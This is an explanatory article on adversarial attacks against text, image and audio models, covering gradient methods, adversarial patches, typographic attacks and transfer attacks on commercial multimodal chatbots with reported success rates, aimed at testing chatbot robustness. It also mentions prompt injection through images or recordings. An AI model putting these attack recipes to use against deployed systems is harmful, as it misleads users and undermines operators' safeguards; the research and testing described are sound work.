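# Adversarial attacks on text, audio and image models, and what they mean for testing chatbots

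## What is an adversarial attack, and what does it mean to omit or to add?

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning model fail by controlling its input. The attacker controls only the photograph, sentence or recording that the model receives. Some of the first cases involved spam filters. In 2004 two research groups showed that senders could write messages that simple statistical filters would misjudge. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind image recognition and, later, chatbots. When they altered photographs too slightly for a person to notice, the network labelled them differently. The US standards institute NIST (2025) recounts this history in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and distinguishes these attacks from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data or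 the model before anyone uses it.

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a model's input, made to see whether the output changes. It need not be hostile, and inputs are also often damaged by accident. People mistype and scanning software garbles letters, as *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) points out, whereas an attacker selects the small edits that do the most harm by some measure. The same misspelling can be an accident, a test item or an attack, depending on how it came about. This difference matters when interpreting results, because a model may answer correctly despite a hundred random typos and still fail on one that an attacker picked after trying a thousand.

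### Two definitions of an adversarial example

Researchers use the term "adversarial example" broadly for any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, and narrowly for a small change to an input that the model had handled correctly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted the broad definition and criticised security research for using the narrow one while rarely tying it to a real threat.

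The narrow definition doesn't cover a spammer who draws an advertisement from scratch as a picture to get it past a filter, because there is no original to stay close to. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by how much freedom they have. Some might have to alter a given input undetectably. A pirate restreaming a boxing match only needs to preserve the match, since viewers will put up with cropping. Someone who hides a command for a voice assistant in a voicemail can use any sound that seems innocent, and a spammer can use any message that still carries the advertisement. A thief with a stolen phone can use anything that opens the face lock. The team looked for a real product whose attackers would need undetectable changes, and in 2018 found none.

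Their most telling example is a stop sign. Researchers had shown that stickers could make an image classifier misread one, and had presented this as a danger to self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind can also knock signs over, so the designers of self-driving cars already have to account for missing signs.

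Evidence from real attackers also supports the wide definition. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the counterfeit websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector's image model had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing an optimal change. The sample excludes pages that fooled the detector outright, since those would not have been marked as uncertain. Even so, it shows that real attackers use crude removal, and the wide definition better describes what a working chatbot will face. The narrow definition remains in use because it can be stated exactly.

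### The formal statement, and the trouble with size

Write *f* for the model, *x* for the original input, *d* for the change and *e* for the largest change allowed. The attacker's problem is then:

find *d* with size(*d*) ≤ *e* such that *f*(*x* + *d*) is wrong.

In an untargeted attack any error will do: a cat labelled as anything but a cat. In a targeted attack the output must be the one that the attacker chose in advance, say "dog". Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, also turn the problem around and ask for the smallest *d* that causes an error. If *y* is the correct label, the quantity

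*r*(*x*) = min size(*d*) subject to *f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *y*

is the model's robustness at that one input, and the average over many inputs is a score for the model as a whole. A higher score means that an attacker has to alter more.

The size of a change to an image is easy to compute, because an image is a grid of numbers, usually from 0 to 255, but it is only loosely tied to what people see. Suppose an attacker raises one number by 100 in one copy of a picture, and raises 10,000 numbers by 1 each in another. L0 is the count of altered numbers, which is 1 for the first copy and 10,000 for the second. L∞ is the largest single alteration, which is 100 for the first and 1 for the second. L2, the square root of the sum of the squared alterations, is exactly 100 for both, although the first change is concentrated in one speck and the second is spread too thinly to notice. Gilmer and colleagues give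 the example of shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel, which hardly any viewer will notice, yet for most images the change is large on every measure of this kind.

A sound recording is also a list of numbers, thousands of samples a second, so the same measures apply. Audio researchers often prefer a ratio that compares the energy of the original sound with the energy of what the attacker added. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of three models that take sound, video and text together, altered only the sound and reports that attacks can succeed at "low perceptual distortions", with that ratio at 0 or above. Zero on this scale means that the added sound carries as much energy as the original. Many listeners would call that loud, so describing the distortion as "low" is a judgement, even though the ratio itself is precise.

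Words can't be changed by small amounts in this way, since there is no halfway point between "max" and "min". *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) keeps the plus sign in *x* + *d* but uses it for whatever operation suits the medium, such as adding pixel values to an image or altering a text's tokens, the word fragments into which a language model splits its input. The number of altered letters is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Turning "reason" into "reaspn", an example from *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), changes one letter and barely affects a reader's understanding, while turning "max" into "min" changes two and reverses the task. Text researchers therefore need people to judge how much an edit changed the meaning. For *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021),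 three annotators checked the edited sentences, because deleting a word, negating it or even swapping in a synonym can change what a sentence means.

### Omission and commission

An omission perturbation removes part of the input, such as letters, facts, image regions, sound, or a whole channel (for example, a video's audio track). A commission perturbation adds something or alters what is there. Substitution counts as commission because it replaces old material with new.

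*Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) gives a text example of each, starting from an instruction that tells a model to act as "a sentiment classification agent". Deleting the word "agent" is an omission, and inserting symbols to give "senti!ment c#lass@ification" is a commission. With an image of a stop sign, cropping out the sign is an omission and sticking tape on it is a commission. With a speech recording, cutting out half a second is an omission and mixing in traffic noise is a commission.

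Some changes are hard to classify as omission or commission. A black bar over a face adds black pixels, but it counts as an omission because it hides the face. The same bar printed with somebody else's face would be a commission. Blurring could count as either, because it removes detail but leaves the object in place.

"Omission" and "commission" are descriptive labels here, not established terms for changes to an input. The literature mostly uses "deletion", "insertion" and "substitution", while the survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) refers to "adding, deleting, flipping, or swapping" pieces of text. A search found no earlier work that divides input changes into omissions and commissions, though some may exist. When "omission" appears in an attack's name, it concerns training. The attack in *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (2021) leaves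 chosen samples out of the training set, and the one in *Deception by Omission* (2023) withholds data so that a learning algorithm infers the wrong causes.

The distinction is more familiar when applied to a model's output. An error of omission leaves out something that should be there, and an error of commission says or does something it should not. *HAD* (2025), which is about detecting false or unsupported statements in generated text, has two similar categories. "Information omission" means that the answer lacks necessary material from the input, and "baseless information" means that the answer contains material that was not in the input. For speech recognition, *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) similarly distinguishes invented content from simpler errors such as dropped words.

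Whether an attack omits something from the input or adds something to it does not determine whether the output will have an omission or an addition. The table below shows four invented cases in which a program transcribes the same voicemail, "The meeting is on Tuesday. Bring the signed contract".

| Change to the input | Output error of omission | Output error of commission |
|---|---|---|
| **Omission** | A cut removes "signed". The transcript runs on smoothly and marks no gap. | A cut removes "Tuesday". The transcript has "Monday", which nobody said. |
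| **Commission** | Loud music covers the second sentence. The transcript stops after the first. | An attacker mixes in a faint, computed sound. The transcript has "Cancel the contract". |

The cancelled contract is very like a laboratory result. According to NIST, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner could produce a recording that closely resembled an existing one but that a speech recogniser transcribed as whatever text they chose. The invented "Monday" is easier for a tester to miss, because nobody put anything false into the input and a test that only adds things would never trigger it.

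### Stay, change or withhold

To judge whether a model has failed after a change to its input, we first have to decide whether it should keep its answer, change it, or withhold it. Depending on the case, either a changed or an unchanged output can be a failure.

Attack research usually assumes that a model's output should stay the same when its input is edited. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) states this convention and counts an attack as successful if the output changes. The assumption is reasonable for typos, but not for edits that change the meaning. For those, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* advises testers either to drop the item or to change the expected answer.

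A model is over-sensitive if its output changes in response to an input change that should not matter, and over-stable if its output stays the same after a change that should matter. Researchers have looked for both failures in dialogue models.

Over-sensitivity is the easier of the two to demonstrate. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates meaning-preserving edits for testers, lists twelve cases in which such an edit changed a model's correct answer to a wrong one, three for each of four kinds of edit. It also offers a control that returns the text unchanged, so testers can separate the effect of an edit from mistakes the model makes anyway. The twelve cases show that the failure happens, but not how often.

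The closest experiment on over-stability is in Ismailov and Asanova's *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025). They took 50 programming problems from the website LeetCode and altered each description in up to ten cumulative steps. One series of edits deleted a tenth of the remaining words at each step, which a model should ignore or ask about. Another swapped a pivotal word, such as "max" for "min", which should change the program. A further series replaced ordinary nouns with obscure jargon, so that "characters" became "graphemes" and then "phonemes", and the right response to these edits is arguable. The researchers ran the models' programs against the tests for the *original* problem, so a pass means that the model solved the unaltered task.

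After the deletions, 85 per cent of the programs still passed. After the word swaps, 54 per cent failed the old tests, which Ismailov and Asanova count as adapting to the new task. The other 46 per cent still solved the original problem, which was no longer the one described.

Both figures need some care. Removing a tenth of the remaining prompt ten times leaves 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of the original, whereas the abstract reports a loss of 90 per cent. The function's name also stayed in place, and a descriptive name can reveal the task. When the researchers replaced it with a neutral word, the median pass rate fell to 65 per cent. Some of the shortened prompts may therefore still have supported the right answer, and passing on those is not a fault. The 54 per cent, by contrast, errs in the models' favour, because a program can fail the old tests simply because it is broken, and the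 models failed roughly 8 to 15 per cent of the exercises before any edits. Both results come from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, models of mid-2025, and the rates may differ for current ones. The design is more reliable than the figures because it fixes in advance which edits a model should ignore and which it should follow.

Abstention means declining to answer, or asking for what is missing, when the input does not support an answer. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot for a safe dose of a medicine and leaves out the child's weight. If the chatbot gives the same dose that it gave when it knew the weight, it is over-stable. If it gives a different dose, it passes the over-stability test because its output has changed, but the answer is still an error of commission because nothing in the question supports it. Needless abstention is also a failure. A chatbot that refuses to answer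 a complete question because of a stray comma is over-sensitive, even though it has asserted nothing false.

### Access, transfer and the counting of success

How much an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can calculate which change to the input raises the error fastest. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access falls between the two, for instance when an attacker knows a model's architecture but not its weights. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) warn that open-source models are particularly exposed to white-box attacks because anyone can download and inspect them. According to NIST, recent black-box techniques can still evade classifiers with relatively few queries, typically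 fewer than 1,000.

Keeping a model's weights secret gives limited protection, because an attack built on one model often transfers to another. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute, uses full access to it to build an attack, and tries that attack on the real target. Some perturbations are also universal, meaning that one fixed change causes failures on many different inputs. NIST describes small universal patterns that cause errors when added to most images and that transfer between network designs. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* calls the counterpart in text a universal adversarial trigger, which is a short sequence of tokens that pushes a model towards the same output whatever text it accompanies. Such an attack takes much more effort to find than to reuse. If the target has a defence, a fair test also requires an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge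 of that defence.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker reaches the stated goal. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing that goal. *SoundBreak* reports success rates of up to 96 per cent for untargeted attacks, in which any sufficiently wrong output counts as a success. The 96 per cent is the best result among several models, benchmarks and methods. A 10 per cent success rate at forcing one chosen sentence into an answer could be a more serious finding.

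Speech recognition has a measure of its own, the word error rate:

word error rate = (words substituted + words deleted + words inserted) ÷ words actually spoken.

If a transcript of the eight-word warning "Do not take the tablets with grapefruit juice" drops "not", its word error rate is one in eight, or 12.5 per cent. A transcript that has "tablet" instead of "tablets" gets the same score. The measure adds omissions (deleted words) to commissions (inserted and substituted words) and weighs every word alike, so a transcript with a low error rate can still be dangerous. The rate can also exceed 100 per cent if enough words are inserted.

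### How text, images and sound enter a chatbot

A chatbot that accepts pictures runs on a vision-language model, and one that accepts sound directly runs on an audio-language model. Jain and colleagues describe the usual arrangement in three steps. An encoder for each kind of input turns it into lists of numbers, a fusion stage combines these into one joint representation, and a decoder generates the reply from that. In symbols, with *X*₁ to *X*ₙ as the inputs:

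*Z*ᵢ = *E*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ), then *Z* = fuse(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ), then *Y* = *g*(*Z*).

An attack can enter at any *X*ᵢ. Developers often build a chatbot with an encoder already trained on images alone or sound alone, and the chatbot inherits that encoder's weaknesses. A disturbance that fools an ordinary image classifier may also fool the chatbot's image encoder, and the error passes into every later stage. The fusion stage adds another danger, because a manipulated picture can change how the model interprets an unaltered question.

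Unlike a human reader, a language model receives text as tokens, so a typo can break a familiar word into rare fragments. A filler such as "um" makes the prompt longer but leaves the other words intact. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* compares the two kinds of edit because of this difference.

Sound can reach a language model directly through an audio encoder, or through a separate speech recogniser that passes on only a transcript. With a recogniser, as Kapoor and colleagues note, an attack on the voice becomes an attack on the text. If the recogniser drops a word without marking the gap, the language model receives a sentence with no sign that anything is missing, and so little to prompt a clarifying question.

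Attackers can also use any of these inputs for prompt injection. They place instructions in text, an image or a recording that a chatbot processes, and the chatbot follows them as if its user or operator had given them.

Researchers have studied attacks through some types of input much more than others. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio. Their selection excludes attacks on text-only models and work that wasn't peer reviewed, so the count understates research on text, but the shortage of research on audio appears to be real.

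## How can a small change to an image mislead a model?

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image models, enters the network as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. An attacker who can change each number only slightly can still change all of them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* how the effects of these small changes can add up to a large change in the output, and based a fast method of attack on that argument.

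### How tiny changes add up

The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and sums the results. Suppose that a positive total means "cat" and a negative total means "dog", that pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may move each value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. To push the total up, the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. Each move adds a little to the total, and together they add

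150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

Now suppose the attacker picks each direction by tossing a coin. About half the moves raise the total and half lower it, so they nearly cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

Both altered pictures differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, but the aligned change shifts the classifier's total 388 times as much as the random one. If the classifier converts its total into a probability with the usual logistic function, the aligned shift of 5.9 can raise the probability of "cat" from 5 per cent to 95 per cent. The random shift of 0.015 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point from the same starting point. The equal weights are a simplification. If the weights varied around the same average size, the random shift would be somewhat larger and the aligned shift would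 stay the same.

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. They changed each pixel value by up to 0.25, a quarter of the full range. The classifier misread 1.6 per cent of the original digits and 99 per cent of the altered ones. People can still read the altered digits easily because the originals are almost pure black and white.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

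A deep network has no single fixed weight for each pixel. For any one image, though, it has a gradient, which gives the effect of a slight change in each pixel on the network's loss. The loss is the number that training reduces, and it is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training calculates how the loss depends on the weights and adjusts the weights to lower it. The fast gradient sign method calculates how the loss depends on the pixels and adjusts the pixels to raise it:

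*d* = *e* × sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*)).

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label, *L* the loss and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. Taking the sign keeps only whether each value should go up or down, so every value changes by the full allowance *e*. The attacker adds *d* to the image in a single step. If the network were exactly linear, no other change within the same limit would increase the loss more.

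The method is designed to be fast and needs only one gradient calculation. When it could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, on a scale where the values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, it made a network misclassify 87 per cent of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set. The network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6 per cent. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a much larger network of the time, with alterations about as small as an image file can record.

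Allowing bigger changes to the pixels doesn't necessarily make the attack more effective. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that the method produced error rates of 63 to 69 per cent on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, for allowances from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. This is probably because the gradient describes the loss close to the original image and is a poor guide further away.

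### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take short steps and recalculate the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this method, projected gradient descent, in detail:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + *a* × sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*))).

The attack starts from a random point within the permitted distance of the original. It moves every value by a small amount *a* in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any value that is more than *e* from the original to within that limit. The attack repeats these steps until the loss stops rising. The attacker can then start again from another random point and keep the most damaging result.

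The attack searches for the worst error possible within a fixed limit. Nobody can prove that the search has found it, because the loss has many separate peaks. To see how much the peaks differ, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, even though the end points lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. If they are right, a network that withstands this attack should withstand other gradient attacks too. For this reason, they also used it for adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images.

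### The smallest change: Carlini and Wagner's attack

Projected gradient descent fixes the size of the change and makes the error as bad as possible. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fixed the error and made the change as small as possible. They chose a wrong label *t* in advance and solved

minimise size(*d*)² + *c* × *h*(*x* + *d*),

where *h*(*x*′) = max(highest score of any other label − score of *t*, −*k*).

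The first term keeps the picture close to the original. The second is positive while some other label scores higher than *t*, and reaches zero when *t* ties for the highest score. Setting *k* above zero makes the attack continue until *t* leads by a margin, which Carlini and Wagner did when they wanted an example to transfer to another network. The constant *c* sets the balance between the terms. If it is too small, the attack rarely succeeds, and if it is too large, the search moves too quickly towards *t* and alters the picture more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found a good value by repeatedly halving the range.

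Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner wrote each new value as ½(tanh(*u*) + 1), which lies in that range for any *u*, so the search could vary *u* freely. They then rounded the results to values an image file can hold.

Their choice to base *h* on the network's raw scores, rather than the probabilities the network computes from them, also matters. When a network is confident, slightly changing the picture barely changes its probabilities, so a search based on them has almost no gradient to follow at the start. In one formulation, the gradient was roughly half a million times steeper near the adversarial example than near the original, so no single *c* works well at both points. Carlini and Wagner compared seven formulations and found that the worst, which was the loss earlier researchers had most often recommended, needed about three times as much distortion as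 the best.

In an extreme case, they made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, give wrong labels by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. This is the same 1/255 change as in the worked example, but on a real deep network. They also defeated defensive distillation, a training technique that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent, on every image they tried. A successful attack puts an upper limit on a model's robustness, because the smallest change that fools the model can't be larger than the one the attack found. A failed attack doesn't show that the model is robust, because the attack may be weak.

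### Why random noise misses the weakness

All three methods need the model's gradients. A tester without them might add random noise to pictures and see whether the answers change. The worked example suggests this will find very little. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this on real networks in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. They first attacked each image with a gradient method and recorded the size of the smallest successful change. They then tried 2,000 random changes up to ten times as large, and counted the image as vulnerable to noise if any of them changed the label.

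On ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier, the gradient attack worked on 94.2 per cent of the images. The random changes altered the label for only 2.5 per cent of those images. For VGG19, another standard classifier, the figures were 97.1 and 1.4 per cent.

Sutton and colleagues also derived a limit for an idealised case. Suppose that an image of *n* numbers lies at distance *s* from a flat boundary between two labels, and that the tester draws random changes of size up to *r*. The chance that one draw crosses the boundary is at most

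½ × (1 − *s*²/*r*²)^(*n*/2).

With 150,528 numbers and *r* ten times *s*, this probability is so close to zero that no amount of random testing would help. With the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about one in ten million. Yet on CIFAR-10, noise ten times as large as the attack fooled the model on 41 per cent of the attackable test images, and noise five times as large did so on 2.6 per cent. The theory correctly predicts that noise fools the model more often on smaller images, but it greatly understates how often. Either the real boundaries curve, or there were smaller attacks that the researchers did not find.

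Training with random noise is also a poor way to make a model more robust. When Sutton and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, the networks lost much of their accuracy and remained about as easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had found something similar ten years earlier. Their network misclassified 89.4 per cent of attacked digits after ordinary training, and 86.2 or 90.4 per cent after training with random noise, depending on the type of noise.

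### Why do such examples exist?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes can mislead deep networks because the networks behave almost linearly. Designers build them from nearly linear components, which are easier to train, so small changes add up much as they do in a weighted sum. The success of the one-step attack is some evidence for this. Carlini and Wagner also found that the raw score of the target label changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, as they moved in a straight line from an original image to its adversarial version.

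*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption more directly by calculating exactly where a network's response bends. The original images and their adversarial versions lay on different linear pieces, and the response bent more often in the attack direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. The result does rule out the literal version, in which the network is one linear function around each image. But a response with many slight bends can still rise steadily, so the result is compatible with Carlini and Wagner's, and the worked example still holds as an approximation.

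Near-linearity explains how small changes add up, but not which patterns the network responds to. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced the problem to the training data. Photographs contain patterns that predict the label well, but people don't use them and a tiny change can reverse them. The paper calls these patterns non-robust features. A network trained only to predict labels tends to use them because they improve its accuracy.

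In one experiment, researchers slightly altered photographs so that a network mislabelled them, then used the wrong labels to build a training set. A photograph of a dog, for example, was altered until the network labelled it "cat" and then stored as "cat". To a person, almost every picture in the set had the wrong label, and only faint patterns in the picture matched it. A new network trained on these pictures still learned to classify ordinary photographs it had never seen. That would be hard to explain if the attack had merely exploited a glitch in the first network. The result would also explain why attacks transfer between models, because separate models that learn from similar photographs will pick up similar patterns.

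Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of these patterns are small parts of features people do use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, so they are less strange than they first appear. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

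*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some adversarial examples don't directly use such features. It calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. The distinction should matter when attacking a chatbot whose weights are secret, because a blind spot in one network gives little reason to expect the same one in another, while a pattern in the data may mislead both.

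### Stickers and written words

The changes described so far are faint and cover the whole picture. An attacker can instead alter a small region as much as they like, as with the stickers on the stop sign. They can design such a patch using the same gradients, but with a limit on its area rather than on the change to each pixel. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Tom Brown and colleagues at Google printed a sticker that, when placed beside a banana, made a classifier label the banana as a toaster. A person could see the sticker but would still have recognized the banana.

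*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) applied a similar limit to models that write captions. These models divide a picture into a grid of small squares. Parekh changed only 7 of 577 squares, about 1.2 per cent of the picture, and the models produced captions chosen in advance in 94 to 96 per cent of cases. The attack is universal, meaning that the same change works on different pictures. Some of the chosen captions contained slang that content filters do not detect.

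An attacker can mislead a model without any computation by adding written words to an image. In the best-known demonstration, from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and the image model CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP learned by matching pictures from the internet with their captions, and words in such pictures often name what is shown. The error therefore comes from relying on a cue that is usually helpful. Chatbots can't simply ignore writing in images, because users also want them to read signs and documents. The 2021 result is for a classifier, so it doesn't give a failure rate for present-day chatbots.

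### Do false descriptions transfer to commercial models?

Attackers rely on transfer against the leading chatbots, whose weights are secret. They compute the change on public image encoders, most often versions of CLIP, and send the altered image to the chatbot. To do this, the attacker picks a second image as the target and alters the first until the public encoders represent the two similarly. If the chatbot's own encoder works in a similar way, the chatbot will describe what is in the target.

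*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives two examples. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 all described a picture of a panda as a dog after an attack that used a dog as the target. They also described an altered picture of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. These are individual examples, and measuring how often such attacks succeed would require a larger test.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced M-Attack in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, after noticing that failed attacks produced something like even noise, with no recognisable detail from the target image. Each step of M-Attack takes a random crop of the picture, at least half its size, and changes it so that three CLIP encoders represent it more like the target. Over 300 steps, this builds up detail from the target, mostly near the centre. They tested 100 images against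 commercial models. The table gives the success rates for three limits on how far each colour value could change, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Largest change per value | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

The size of the change matters a great deal. But real attackers seldom need their changes to go unnoticed, as Gilmer and colleagues argued, so the bottom row is more relevant to most of them.

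The 95 per cent success rate also depends on how Li and colleagues defined success. They had the chatbot caption both the altered picture and the target, then had a language model score the similarity of the two captions, counting anything above 0.3 as a success. That threshold is low, but an older attack had success rates of only 0 to 2 per cent under the same rule, so unrelated captions seldom pass by chance. The team also listed keywords for each target, such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o's captions matched at least a quarter of the keywords for 82 per cent of the images, but matched all of them for only 13 per cent. In a successful attack, then, the description moved towards the target but usually did not reproduce it in full.

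*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) shows that a strict threshold greatly lowers the success rates. (MLLMs are multimodal large language models, which take images or sound as well as text.) When success required a similarity of 0.9, M-Attack succeeded on 0.3 to 3.1 per cent of pictures across nine configurations of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini models. The paper's own stronger attack reached 3.3 to 15 per cent. An attacker will usually fail to make a model give one precise false description, but has a much better chance of making it get the main object wrong.

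Even a failed attack can make a model's answer worse. Li and colleagues examined the failures of three older attacks and found that Gemini 2.0 had given vague descriptions, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", in 45 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on the attack. GPT-4o did so in 6 to 21 per cent. If a person can clearly see what the picture shows, a vague description is an error of omission, but a targeted success rate does not count it.

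Untargeted attacks are easier because they only have to make the caption stop fitting the picture. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded about 67 per cent of the time on GPT-4o and 68 per cent on Claude 3.5, averaged over a range of thresholds. In the targeted test, Claude 3.5 had appeared much more robust than GPT-4o.

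Newer models remain vulnerable. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) improved M-Attack after finding that its gradients pointed in almost unrelated directions from one crop to the next, even when the crops largely overlapped. They averaged the gradients over several crops at each step, which gave a steadier direction. The improved attack succeeded 61 per cent of the time on GPT-6.1 Sol, 60 per cent on GPT-6 Astra and 97 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

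Other teams have refined the same approach. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, matched the target's local details as well as its overall content, and varied brightness and colour balance during the attack. They report that it consistently did better than earlier attacks on both open and commercial models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a higher success rate against the later Claude 4.7 (76.5 per cent) than against Claude 4.6 (69.2 per cent).

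Claude models used to be harder to mislead than GPT models, but the order has reversed since 2025. The original M-Attack succeeded 95 per cent of the time on GPT-4o and 29 per cent on Claude 3.5. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the same attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 85 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two experiments may have used different settings, but the strict test above also found the Claude models easier to mislead than the GPT models. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which altered pictures and text together, also found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models.

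A transfer rate depends partly on which encoders the attacker used, so these figures alone don't establish progress at OpenAI or decline at Anthropic. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), attacks transfer less well to commercial models because those models differ more from the public ones on which attackers build. A chatbot could therefore score well because its encoder is unlike CLIP, and lose that advantage once someone publishes an encoder more like its own. *DarkLLM* (2026) reports only 65 per cent for M-Attack on GPT-4o, whereas Li and colleagues reported 95, and the choice of encoders may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues saw success fall by about 40 per cent when they stopped combining encoders.

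Reasoning before answering does not seem to help either. Li and colleagues reached 94 per cent on o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in text before it replies. They reached 35 per cent on the reasoning version of Claude 3.7, against 37 per cent on the standard version. They suggest that such models reason only over text and use the same image encoders as the standard versions. If so, the model already has the false description when it starts reasoning.

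Most of these attacks must be computed separately for each picture. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) tries to avoid this by using a single perturbation that steers many different pictures towards one chosen target. It describes itself as the first study of such attacks on closed commercial models and reports that they transfer well.

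## What does a model do when part or all of an image is missing?

The image attacks described so far exploit over-sensitivity, but when part or all of an image is missing, over-stability is the greater worry. An over-stable model answers as if nothing were missing, even when an editor has removed the engines from a picture of an aeroplane or a user's photograph has failed to upload. Research on plain image classifiers produced the theory of this failure, and recent experiments have looked for it in vision-language models.

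### Different pictures, identical output

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that loses no information until its last step. It turns a picture's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, and running it backwards recovers the picture exactly. To pick a label, the classifier uses only 1,000 of those numbers, one score for each ImageNet label, and ignores the rest.

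The team combined the scores from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another, and ran the network backwards to produce a new picture. It looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The ignored numbers therefore contained nearly everything that a person would use to recognise the object. The classifier was about as accurate as VGG19, with an error rate on ImageNet of 29.5 per cent against VGG19's 28.7 per cent. A gradient-based version of the attack also worked on ResNet152, a standard network, though the scores matched only approximately.

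Jacobsen and colleagues call such a picture an invariance-based adversarial example. It is a case of over-stability, which they attribute to the way classifiers learn. Standard training raises *I*(*y*; *s*), the information that the scores *s* carry about the correct label *y*. It does nothing to lower *I*(*y*; *n*), the information about the label that stays in the ignored numbers *n*.

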